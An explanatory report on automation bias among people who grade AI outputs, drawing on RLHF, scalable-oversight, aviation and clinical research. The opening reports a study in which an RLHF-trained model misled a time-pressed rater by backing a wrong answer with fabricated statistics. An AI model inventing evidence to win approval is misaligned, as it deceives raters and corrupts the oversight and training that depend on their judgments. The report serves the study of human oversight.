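# Automation bias in people who grade AI outputs

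## Automation bias and the work of grading AI outputs

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking, or to miss a problem because the automation did not flag it. Psychologists first measured it in pilots, and medical researchers later looked for it in clinicians who use diagnostic software. It may also affect raters, the people who judge, compare or label what AI models produce. Developers use raters' judgments both to train models and to test whether they are accurate and safe. A rater who accepts a model's output too readily could therefore make both the training and the testing less reliable.

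For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues hired 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, to check a model's answers to questions about long articles. Each rater had three minutes and saw the article, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. One question asked what would follow from redirecting funds towards open-access journals, which are free to read. The model wrongly answered that publishers would end up with more money. It supported this with apparent quotations saying that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy and $16 billion to the American one. The rater wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." Wen and colleagues classed the statistics as fabricated. Even genuine figures of this kind would have been irrelevant, since they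 measure gains to national economies and the question was about publishers' funds.

The rater was not obviously careless. The job paid twice as much for a correct judgment as for a wrong one, and a training round had already removed people who agreed blindly with the model. The model (Llama-2-7B, from 2023) was small and is now old. But a single case cannot show why the rater agreed. The rater may have deferred to a machine. Or three minutes may have been too short for an article of some 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and a human author with the same invented figures might have been just as convincing.

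### The errors and the biases behind them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence on the risks of AI, describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It finds that the bias persists with new AI tools, though its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

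*Automation*, Skitka's report on experiments for NASA, defines two kinds of error that the bias causes in people who work with automated aids. A commission error happens when someone follows an automated directive that is wrong, either without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts it. The rater in the open-access case made this kind of error. An omission error happens when someone fails to notice a problem because the aid didn't detect it. For example, a tool that highlights suspected bugs in a model's code might highlight nothing in a file that contains a bug, and the rater might then approve the file without noticing it.

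Complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system that has usually been reliable. A rater who has found fifty verdicts in a row to be correct may not open the sources for the fifty-first. The rater is complacent even if that verdict is also correct and no error results. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on automated aids, describes complacency as occurring when several tasks compete for a person's attention.

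Anchoring is the pull of a previously seen value or answer on a person's judgment, and it can happen without a machine or any trust in one. For example, a rater who would have given an essay 4 points out of 10 sees a suggested score of 8 and settles on 6. The suggestion has changed the score even though the rater did not accept it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, examines both anchoring and automation bias. For automation bias, it looks at cases where someone abandons a correct first judgment for a wrong output from the system, which is a narrower effect than a shift in scores.

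Confirmation bias leads people to seek out evidence that favours what they already believe and to give it more weight. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) gives an example in which teams answered questions with advice from two AI models. When one model backed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to take up correct advice 64.5% of the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that automation bias and confirmation bias can occur together in people who oversee AI. A judge who expects a model to be competent already holds a belief about its answer before weighing any evidence.

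### What the ratings are for

Developers use ratings to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters first judge a large set of outputs, often by picking the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, so that it can score answers no person has read. They then adjust the original model until its answers get higher scores. One reward model in Wen and colleagues' experiments was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users enter a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for one.

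Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a rater short of time approves it, and whether the reward model predicts approval. Developers want correct answers, but training increases predicted approval. If raters tend to approve a certain kind of false answer, the reward model can learn to give such answers high scores.

RLHF works well only when raters can recognize a good answer. Scalable oversight research looks for methods that still work when they can't. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight as the ability to give models reliable supervision (labels, reward signals or critiques) that stays effective after the models reach broadly human-level performance. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer the term "amplified oversight"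 because "scalable" can also refer to checking a very large number of outputs.

Such methods are hard to test because if a model knows more than everyone, nobody can judge the results. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues developed, avoids this problem by using a task on which the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts supervise the model using the oversight method being tested, without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. At the end of each cycle, the experts judge how well the non-experts did.

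Bowman and colleagues illustrate this with medical advice from GPT-3, a language model from 2020. It had learned from far more medical research than any one clinician, but also from a lot of outdated and false material. People without medical training would try to make it give only sound advice, without consulting clinicians or medical texts. They might, for instance, accept only answers that the model gives consistently and supports with reasonable-sounding evidence. Clinicians would then grade the outcome. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to people who want a piece of software but lack the expertise to judge a model's plan for it.

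Bowman and colleagues simplified the design in their experiment by using multiple-choice questions with known answers, so an answer key replaced the experts. The key also lets researchers sort the questions by whether the model was right, which any measure of over-reliance requires. Non-experts in a sandwiching experiment have good reason to defer, because the model has more knowledge than they do. Recchia and colleagues expect inappropriate deference to grow in this situation.

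### What the rater sees

Experiments on raters differ in how much a machine contributes before the person decides. In the simplest setup, as on Chatbot Arena, the rater reads two answers and picks one, with no hint about which is better. Automation bias in the strict sense cannot occur here because the rater has no recommendation to follow or alarm to wait for. Raters can still make systematic errors, and Wen and colleagues list a preference for assertive, flattering and wordy answers among the known faults of human ratings. But this preference is a response to the answer itself, and might well arise if a person had written it.

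Pre-annotation is the simplest way to give raters a recommendation. A model fills in a label, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", and the rater then accepts or corrects it.

An AI assistant does part of the checking, and its influence on the rater depends on what it shows them. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a fact-checking assistant and showed different groups of raters different parts of its output. Some saw only search results, and others also saw selected quotations from web pages. Further versions added the assistant's reasoning, its verdict, or a percentage for its confidence. A verdict with a confidence score is a full recommendation, whereas raters given a list of quotations have to draw the conclusion themselves.

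In consultancy, one model argues for one answer and responds to the rater's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that everyday use of a language model has this structure, since the user typically reviews a single model's answer. Researchers run consultancy in two versions. In the original version, the experimenter assigns the model's side so that it argues for the correct answer half the time, and a rater who always agrees scores 50%. In open consultancy, the model chooses its own side, and a rater who always agrees gets the same score as the model. Recchia and colleagues used the open version because they were concerned that merely knowing a capable model's real answer might sway a rater. The open-access case was also open consultancy, except that raters could not ask questions.

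In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. This works only if truthful arguments are systematically more persuasive to the judge. Debate also gives the judge no single recommendation to follow, provided the judge does not know which answer the model would have given if asked directly. Recchia and colleagues think judges may well know this in practice, because they will have seen the output they are evaluating or can guess it.

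### Measuring reliance

How often a rater agrees with a model is a poor measure of the rater's judgment. Someone who accepts every output of an accurate system will score well without judging anything. Trust questionnaires do not solve the problem, since a person can distrust a system and still have to rely on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that used stricter measures and found that their definitions were still inconsistent. All of these measures depend on whether the advice was correct.

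Jain and colleagues separate the items on which the assistant's verdict was right from those on which it was wrong. A different group of raters works without the assistant to provide a baseline for both sets. Over-reliance means doing worse with the assistant than without it on items where the assistant is wrong, and under-reliance means still answering wrongly on items where it is right. Only over-reliance requires doing worse than the baseline, so a rater can show some under-reliance even when the assistant improves on the baseline.

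The most important measure for oversight is rater accuracy when the model is wrong, which is the share of the model's errors that the rater catches. Wen and colleagues report its complement, the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that raters consider correct. Jain and colleagues acknowledge one weakness of splitting accuracy by whether the model is right or wrong, which is that the split depends only on the final verdict. An assistant can present sound evidence and still reach a wrong verdict, and a rater who uses that evidence is not over-relying on the assistant.

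Another approach records the participant's answer to each question before and after they see the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes. When the first answer was right and the advice wrong, switching counts as over-reliance and keeping the first answer counts as correct self-reliance. When the first answer was wrong and the advice right, switching counts as correct reliance on the AI and keeping the first answer is a form of under-reliance. Unlike a comparison of group averages, this method identifies the individual decisions that the advice changed.

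The sequential procedure has a drawback for studying raters, though. Making people commit to an answer before they see advice is a form of cognitive forcing, which is known to reduce over-reliance, so the procedure may weaken the effect it is used to measure. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential procedure and only 4 a concurrent one (some used both). Raters who see the model's label or verdict from the start don't have this protection, so much of this literature may understate over-reliance in their work.

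It also matters whether the person and the model together do better than the model alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes studies that compare the pair only with the unaided person. That comparison is too easy to pass when the model is more accurate than the person. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking task, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and unaided individuals 75.1%, so a person who copied every AI verdict would have scored more than 12 percentage points higher than unaided individuals.

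Invented numbers show how the measures can come apart. Suppose a model answers 100 two-choice questions and gets 80 right.

| | Correct where the model is right (80 items) | Correct where the model is wrong (20 items) | Correct overall (100 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | 56 (70%) | 14 (70%) | 70 |
| Rater who sees the model's answer | 76 (95%) | 6 (30%) | 82 |
| Model alone | 80 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 80 |

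Seeing the model's answer raises the rater's score from 70 to 82, which is also higher than the model's score alone. But the rater now approves 14 of the model's 20 errors, compared with 6 when working alone. If these judgments were used for training, more than twice as many false answers would earn approval. Skitka found this pattern in an experiment with a simulated flying task. Students with a monitoring aid handled more of 100 events correctly than students without one (88.67 against 83.68 on average), but missed more of the six events that the aid failed to announce (2.44 against 0.18).

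The result also depends on how good the model is. Let *p* be the share of items the model gets right, *a* the aided rater's accuracy on those items, and *c* the rater's accuracy on the rest. Overall accuracy is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*. The pair beats the model alone only if the rater catches more errors than they spoil right answers, which means (1 − *p*)*c* must be larger than *p*(1 − *a*). In the table, the rater catches 6 errors and spoils 4 right answers. If *a* stays at 95% and *c* at 30%, but the model improves to 95 right answers out of 100, the rater catches 1.5 errors on average and spoils 4.75 right answers. The pair then scores 91.75, below the model's 95. At these values of *a* and *c*, the pair breaks even with the model when the model is right about 86% of the time.

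A better model is also harder to study because it gets few items wrong. Wen and colleagues selected 200 of their 250 questions per task so that right and wrong outputs were evenly balanced, and consultancy with assigned sides achieves a similar balance by design. This makes the task somewhat less realistic, since a rater who sees an error in every second output has more reason to be suspicious than one who sees an error in every twentieth. For one of their studies, Recchia and colleagues instead chose questions that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told participants that the model was usually but not always correct.

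## What pilots and clinicians do when an automated aid is wrong

Research on automation bias began in aviation. Cockpits suit experiments on it because pilots can check an automated message against their instruments. When someone follows a false message, the experimenter knows that the instruments displayed evidence against it.

### Simulated flights

In Skitka's experiment with the monitoring aid, each of the 80 students completed eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered their red zones. Half the students also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

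Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reported that students with an automated aid missed 41% of the six events it failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 3%. The aid gave a wrong instruction at six other events, and the aided students followed about 65% of these instructions. Only one aided student followed none, and 23% followed all six. On the other 88 events, where the aid worked properly, the aided students responded correctly about 94% of the time, compared with 82% for the unaided group.

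The 41% is firmer evidence than the 65%. Both groups faced the same six unannounced events, so the unaided group shows how many people would have missed them without the aid. The wrong instructions have no such baseline, because the unaided students received none. Some students who seemed to obey the aid may have misread a gauge, although such mistakes can hardly explain most of so high a rate.

The students underestimated the aid. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events and that its instructions were about 82% accurate, when both figures were 94%. Errors of both kinds were more common among students who thought that following the aid made them more accurate, and among those who felt that it took over some of their responsibility for watching the gauges and the map. Underestimating the aid's reliability was evidently not enough to make the group as a whole check it.

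In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots rather than students. The pilots were used to "glass" cockpits, where computer screens replace most of the dials. They flew simulated scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors.

Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alerting system falsely indicated an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down an engine in response to the false alert. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. In a separate study the magazine mentions, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down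 an engine, compared with 25% of pilots who used paper checklists.

Skitka had 144 students do the flying task either alone or in pairs, and the pairs made no fewer errors than the students who worked alone. The co-pilot in each pair shared responsibility for monitoring the display but also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Across the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

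The same experiment compared several kinds of warning. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid, but it made no difference. Training that told people they must verify each instruction made no difference either. A third of the participants heard an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. They followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. One possible reason is that a commission error starts with an instruction on the screen, which can remind people of the warning, while nothing prompts them before an omission error.

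### Attention as a common cause

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied how well people supervise an automated monitor. Forty participants completed four half-hour sessions in a flight simulator. They handled tracking and fuel management manually while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

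After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than participants whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or varied. Some participants in the constant condition had a routine that performed poorly throughout, so consistent performance may lead people to stop looking as much as good performance does.

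Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, connects these monitoring lapses with the errors that Mosier and Skitka studied. It treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects that both centre on attention. A person with several tasks tends to give less attention to the one that a machine is handling. Because the machine is usually right, looking away seldom causes a visible problem, and the person learns to look even less. This neglect of the instruments leads to omission errors when the machine gives no warning and to commission errors when it gives a wrong instruction. Parasuraman and Manzey found both effects in experts and novices.

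On this account, someone can look at the right information and still not take it in. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on software that warns prescribers of errors, cites earlier studies of this effect, known as looking but not seeing. People in those studies accepted wrong automated output even though they had opened enough information to show it was wrong. A record of which sources someone opened is therefore weak evidence that they checked the advice.

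Skitka's results only partly fit the account. If the aid had freed the students' attention for other work, their joystick tracking should have improved. It did not, and they reported as much effort as the students without an aid. They clearly paid less attention to the gauges and the map, but the experiment does not show where that attention went.

The 1993 experiment also left the impression that automation bias is a problem of multitasking, which became the prevailing view among researchers who study how people work with machines. Lyell and Coiera (2017) tested that view against the literature in *Automation bias and verification complexity*. They screened 890 papers and kept 40 in which people made errors with an automated aid, although they could have checked it and could have done the task by hand. They rated each task for verification complexity, or how demanding it was to check the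 automation. They found automation bias in single tasks too, typically when people were diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring a system, and when checking was complex. A pilot can check an alert by glancing at a gauge, but a doctor who doubts a suggested diagnosis may have to work through the whole case again.

Lyell and Coiera concluded that automation bias seems to depend on cognitive load, the mental effort a decision requires, whether that effort comes from several tasks or one hard one. But only six of the 40 papers they reviewed were about health care, and few reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

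Direct tests have not supported well the idea that higher cognitive load increases automation bias. In the electronic prescribing experiment, medical students made both omission and commission errors when the software was wrong, but neither harder cases nor interruptions increased the bias. A further analysis found that participants who made omission errors had experienced lower cognitive load than those who made none. The lower load may be a result of relying on the software rather than a cause, since a prescriber who leaves error detection to the software has less to do.

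### Clinicians and their software

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) did the most to bring automation bias to medicine's attention, with a review of 74 papers from several fields. They concluded that the bias "appears to be a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields" (quoted in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*). They proposed measuring it by counting negative consultations, in which a clinician gives up a right answer after seeing wrong advice. In the medical studies they reviewed, clinicians did this in 6% to 11% of cases.

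*Stuck on Suggestions*, the 2026 pathology study, used the same measure. Its 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of laboratory staff. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI, a small image-recognition network trained on breast cancer images, was highly accurate on about half of the study's images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, participants worked with a ten-second countdown for half the images.

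The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. Suppose an image contains 20% tumour cells, and an expert working alone correctly estimates 20%. The AI then shows 40%, and the expert settles on 30%. The expert has moved only halfway towards the AI's estimate, but 30% is on the wrong side of the threshold, so this counts as a negative consultation. Anchoring can therefore cause this kind of error even when the expert doesn't fully accept the AI's answer.

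Participants made 560 estimates with the AI's help. In 67 of these they crossed the threshold to agree with the AI, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38. Those 38 cases are 7% of all 560 estimates, which is the study's headline rate. The AI still made the estimates more accurate on average. It reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when participants had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they did.

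The 7% is the share of all 560 estimates in which an expert abandoned a right answer for a wrong suggestion from the AI. It understates how often experts give in to bad advice, because the 560 include many estimates in which the AI was right and others in which the expert was already wrong, and this error was impossible in both. The chance of giving in is 38 divided by the number of cases in which the expert started out right and the AI was wrong. If there were 140 such cases (an invented figure), the experts would have given in 27% of the time.

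The study also had no group that repeated the task without the AI, so the 7% could be too high. Estimates of tumour cell percentage vary a lot between pathologists, and one pathologist's estimate may also change over two weeks, so some of the 38 reversals might have happened without any advice.

Reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 estimates each. But the wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. The experts also relied on the AI more when they were short of time. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate and 1 means adopting it, their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant change. This would explain the larger errors, since moving closer to a wrong AI estimate takes an expert further from the correct value.

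But the evidence for larger errors is weak. The researchers had too few reversals for a formal test, so they only described the averages. Errors varied widely within each group of 19, and the 8.4-point gap between the averages is only about 1.4 times its standard error if the cases are treated as independent. It could easily have arisen by chance. In other settings, some experiments have found that people under time pressure rely more on automation, while others have found that they rely on it less.

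The AI in the pathology study gave a number and explained it with highlighted cells and example images, whereas a language model can give a doctor paragraphs of argument. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than a model's answer deserves and so makes automation bias more likely. None of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

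### When people resist the machine

People also avoid an algorithm's advice even when it is better than the alternative, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. The pathologists showed something similar, changing sides to agree with the AI in only 12% of their estimates. The researchers describe them as reluctant to accept suggestions, correct or not, that contradicted their first judgment. The researchers did not consider automation bias the main bias at work.

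Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for automation bias in public administration and did not find it. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes their three studies, in which participants made decisions about teachers with the help of a numeric prediction. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first two studies, the source made no significant difference to how often participants followed the prediction. In the third, the participants were civil servants, and they followed the algorithm less often than the human expert.

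These results do not contradict the flight experiments, because the comparison is different. Skitka compared people who had an aid with people who had none, while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from a machine with the same advice from a person. If people follow a wrong prediction equally often from either source, the second comparison shows no automation bias, even though the advice has misled them. The null result means that people gave the machine's advice no more weight than a person's, but they may still have followed it without checking.

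Other research finds that people do give machines' advice some extra weight. Researchers measure the influence of advice by how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the adviser's. According to figures collected in *Stuck on Suggestions*, people typically move about 30% of the way. In experiments by Logg and colleagues (2019) with advice from algorithms, they moved about 45%. General practitioners who estimated cancer risk with an AI moved 54%, and the pathologists 51%. The comparison is loose because these groups did different tasks with advisers of different quality. Moving halfway can also be sensible if the advice is about as good as the person's own estimate and independent of it.

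The pathologists' behaviour is harder to defend when the AI's estimate was further from the truth than their own. They still moved towards it, though less than when it was closer. They seem to have given too little weight to some good suggestions and too much to some bad ones. Averaging their trust across all cases would hide both errors.

### What raises the error rate, and how far expertise protects

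Students, pilots, prescribers and radiologists all make errors with a faulty aid that they would be less likely to make with a correct aid or none. The size of the effect varies between studies, and the published rates measure different things. The 65% in Skitka's experiment is a share of the wrong instructions, while the 7% in pathology is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software made an incorrect judgment 26% more likely, but an average over such different tasks is a poor guide to any one of them.

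*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation is known to increase the bias, which makes clinicians less able to notice when the software fails. Better software can still reduce the number of errors that get past users, but by less than the gain in accuracy suggests. Suppose an aid is wrong 10 times in 100 and its users catch six of those errors, leaving four. If an improved aid halves the errors to five but its users catch only 30% of them, an average of 3.5 remain.

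Expertise partly protects people from automation bias. The clearest evidence is a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a scan looks. Beside each scan they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a newly developed AI product, though the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

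| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups' accuracy differed by no more than three percentage points when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, though they still chose the wrong rating more than half the time. A hospital that watched its radiologists work with a usually correct system would see almost no benefit from experience, because the benefit appears mainly when the system is wrong.

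The figures overstate the harm that wrong advice does on its own. They measure the drop from ratings made with a right suggestion to ratings made with a wrong one, so they also include whatever help the right suggestions gave. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the figures directly to practice, where radiologists would use a real system rather than a simulated one.

Among the pathologists, too, more experienced people relied less on the AI. The researchers sorted participants into four bands, from under five years of experience to over 15. Reliance, measured on the scale from ignoring the AI to adopting its estimate, fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience. The top and bottom bands therefore differed by about 0.18, compared with an average reliance of around 0.5. Only two participants were in the bottom band, so the estimate is weak evidence about beginners. Lower reliance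 is not always better, because experienced pathologists may ignore correct suggestions along with wrong ones.

The pilots who shut down an engine were also professionals, but their experience hardly helped them. One possible reason is that a pilot who has flown for years with a dependable alerting system has also learned that its alerts are usually true. A radiologist who has read thousands of mammograms, on the other hand, can form an opinion without the aid's suggestion and notice that the two disagree. Long practice with a reliable aid may therefore make people more likely to follow it when it is wrong, even though long practice at the task itself may protect them.

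## Lapses of attention, anchoring and sensible deference

A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine and a radiologist who adopts a wrong category have both followed a faulty aid, but perhaps for different reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that people either overlook signs of an error or consider the system's judgment better than their own. For raters, it is useful to distinguish three reasons. In a lapse of attention, the rater has stopped looking closely. In anchoring, the rater looks, but the model's answer influences what they notice and believe. In deference, the rater decides that the model is probably right and that checking is not worth the effort. Each calls for a different remedy. For instance, a rest break may help a tired rater, but it gives no new reason to check to an alert rater who defers to the model.

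### Watching for rare failures

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts how the psychologist Norman Mackworth began in 1943 to study why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Operators lost about 10% to 15% of their efficiency after half an hour. Mackworth reproduced the problem in the laboratory with a clock-like dial whose pointer moved in small jumps, about one a second. Participants typically watched the dial for two hours and had to report occasional double jumps. After 30 minutes, they detected noticeably fewer of them. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

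As Klein and Feltmate explain in *The vigilance decrement* (2025), detections can fall for two reasons. The observer may become less sensitive, meaning less able to tell a signal from its absence, as when a rater no longer notices that a cited page fails to support a claim. Or the observer's criterion may shift, so that they want stronger evidence before they report anything, as when a rater notices something odd about the citation but lets it pass. Researchers can tell the two apart because a stricter criterion also reduces false alarms.

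People are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target, they missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes.

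This effect is a closer parallel to rating than the radar watch is. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are fleeting, while a screening image stays in view until the expert moves on. A model's answer also stays on the screen. In North American breast screening, about three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer. Errors are also rare for someone checking a model that is right 98% of the time. The searchers in these experiments had no automated recommendation to follow, so rarity alone can produce misses that look like automation bias.

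Inattention is part of the cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked mind wandering in 60 people as they searched for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials. They concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander.

Another part is a shift in criterion, and *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) offers good evidence for it. In a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images for prize money, 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were blasts (cancerous cells). One image in three came with feedback on the correct answer. Blasts always made up 20% of the images without feedback, but the researchers varied their share among the feedback images. When that share rose from 20% to 50%,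 people missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms on the images without feedback. Those images had not changed, so people had become more willing to call a cell a blast.

Such a shift can be reasonable. If only one image in 100 contains a target, an ambiguous shape is probably harmless, and someone who wants to be right as often as possible should usually pass the image. The low-prevalence effect therefore reflects both lapses of attention and something close to sensible deference.

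Developers often collect several judgments of each item and take a majority vote, but this doesn't always help. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students who knew that only 10% of the cells were blasts missed 51.1% of the blasts on average. Majority votes of seven students missed slightly more than individuals did. When each person is more likely to miss a target than to catch it, a majority is even more likely to miss it. Voting removes errors that differ from person to person, but these students all erred in the same direction.

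### How a visible answer affects judgment

Raters have to submit a verdict on every item, unlike radar operators, who do nothing when they miss a signal. Raters therefore usually read at least some of the answer, which makes anchoring possible.

The classic demonstration of anchoring comes from a 1974 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, even though the number had no bearing on the question. They proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop too soon.

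A model's answer usually does carry information, so a rater should move towards it to some extent. The error lies in moving too far. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, express this with a modified version of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on new evidence. For a choice between two answers, A and B, a person's final odds in favour of A are:

final odds = (evidence ratio)^α × (AI ratio)^β × (prior ratio)^γ

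The evidence ratio is how much more likely the facts of the case would be if A were correct than if B were. The AI ratio is the same comparison for the AI's output, and the prior ratio is the odds the person would have given before seeing the facts or the AI's output. For an unbiased person, all three exponents equal 1. Anchoring on the AI means β is greater than 1, so the AI's output counts for more than it should. Confirmation bias means γ is greater than 1.

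Suppose a rater with no prior leaning has to predict whether a student passed a course. The student's record favours a fail by 3 to 1. An AI predicts a pass, which it is twice as likely to do for a student who passed as for one who failed. The unbiased odds of a pass are 1/3 × 2, or about 0.67, so the rater should predict a fail. If β is 2, the odds become 1/3 × 4, or about 1.33, and the rater predicts a pass. The rater has read and understood the record but still gives the wrong answer.

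Under this model, an experiment that measures only agreement with the AI can't distinguish raters who anchor on its answer from raters who overestimate its accuracy. With β at 2, the rater treats odds of 2 to 1 as 4 to 1. An unbiased rater who wrongly believed that the AI was right 80% of the time, rather than 67%, would do exactly the same.

Rastogi and colleagues tested the idea on 47 online workers who predicted whether students would pass, with help from a simple statistical model. Participants first practised on 15 cases. They then had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to judge each of 36 more, with the model's prediction visible from the start. In eight of the 36, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. Participants disagreed with these false predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other 28 cases, they disagreed only about 10% of the time,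 however long they had.

The result fits the idea that adjusting away from an anchor takes time. But the researchers had told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, although the predictions it displayed in the test were right only 58.3% of the time. Some participants may simply have believed what they were told. The study also had no unaided baseline for the eight reversed cases. The estimated time effect was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points of extra disagreement per second.

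Rastogi and colleagues draw on a theory that treats insufficient adjustment as a rational trade-off between time and accuracy. In this theory, people stop adjusting when the gain in accuracy no longer justifies more time spent thinking, so anchoring starts to resemble deference.

### When deferring makes sense

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people choose, perhaps unconsciously, between checking an AI's answer and accepting it with almost no effort. To make this choice, people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If this is correct, they should accept fewer wrong answers when checking is easier or the benefit of being right is greater.

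The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who looked for which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, without comparing it to an unaided baseline. Without an explanation, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. In the hardest mazes, highlighting the AI's proposed route reduced acceptance, because people could follow the line and see where it crossed a wall. Highlighting made no difference in easy mazes, where solving the maze was about as quick as checking the route. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") was tedious to follow and worked less well than highlighting.

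In another version, the route changed colour after it crossed a wall, and participants accepted none of the wrong suggestions. Only 15 people saw this version, with about three wrong suggestions each, so the true acceptance rate could be several per cent. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than 1 cent.

These results count against the view that people follow machines whatever the circumstances. But the mazes were unusually well suited to checking, because every wrong suggestion came with an explanation that exposed the error. A language model can support a false answer with an argument that has no visible flaw, as with the invented statistics about open-access journals. Reading such an argument takes effort and may not reveal the mistake.

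People describe their own habits in similar terms. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry and when the system had been doing well. One called this a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped checking, which sounds more like a lapse than a decision.

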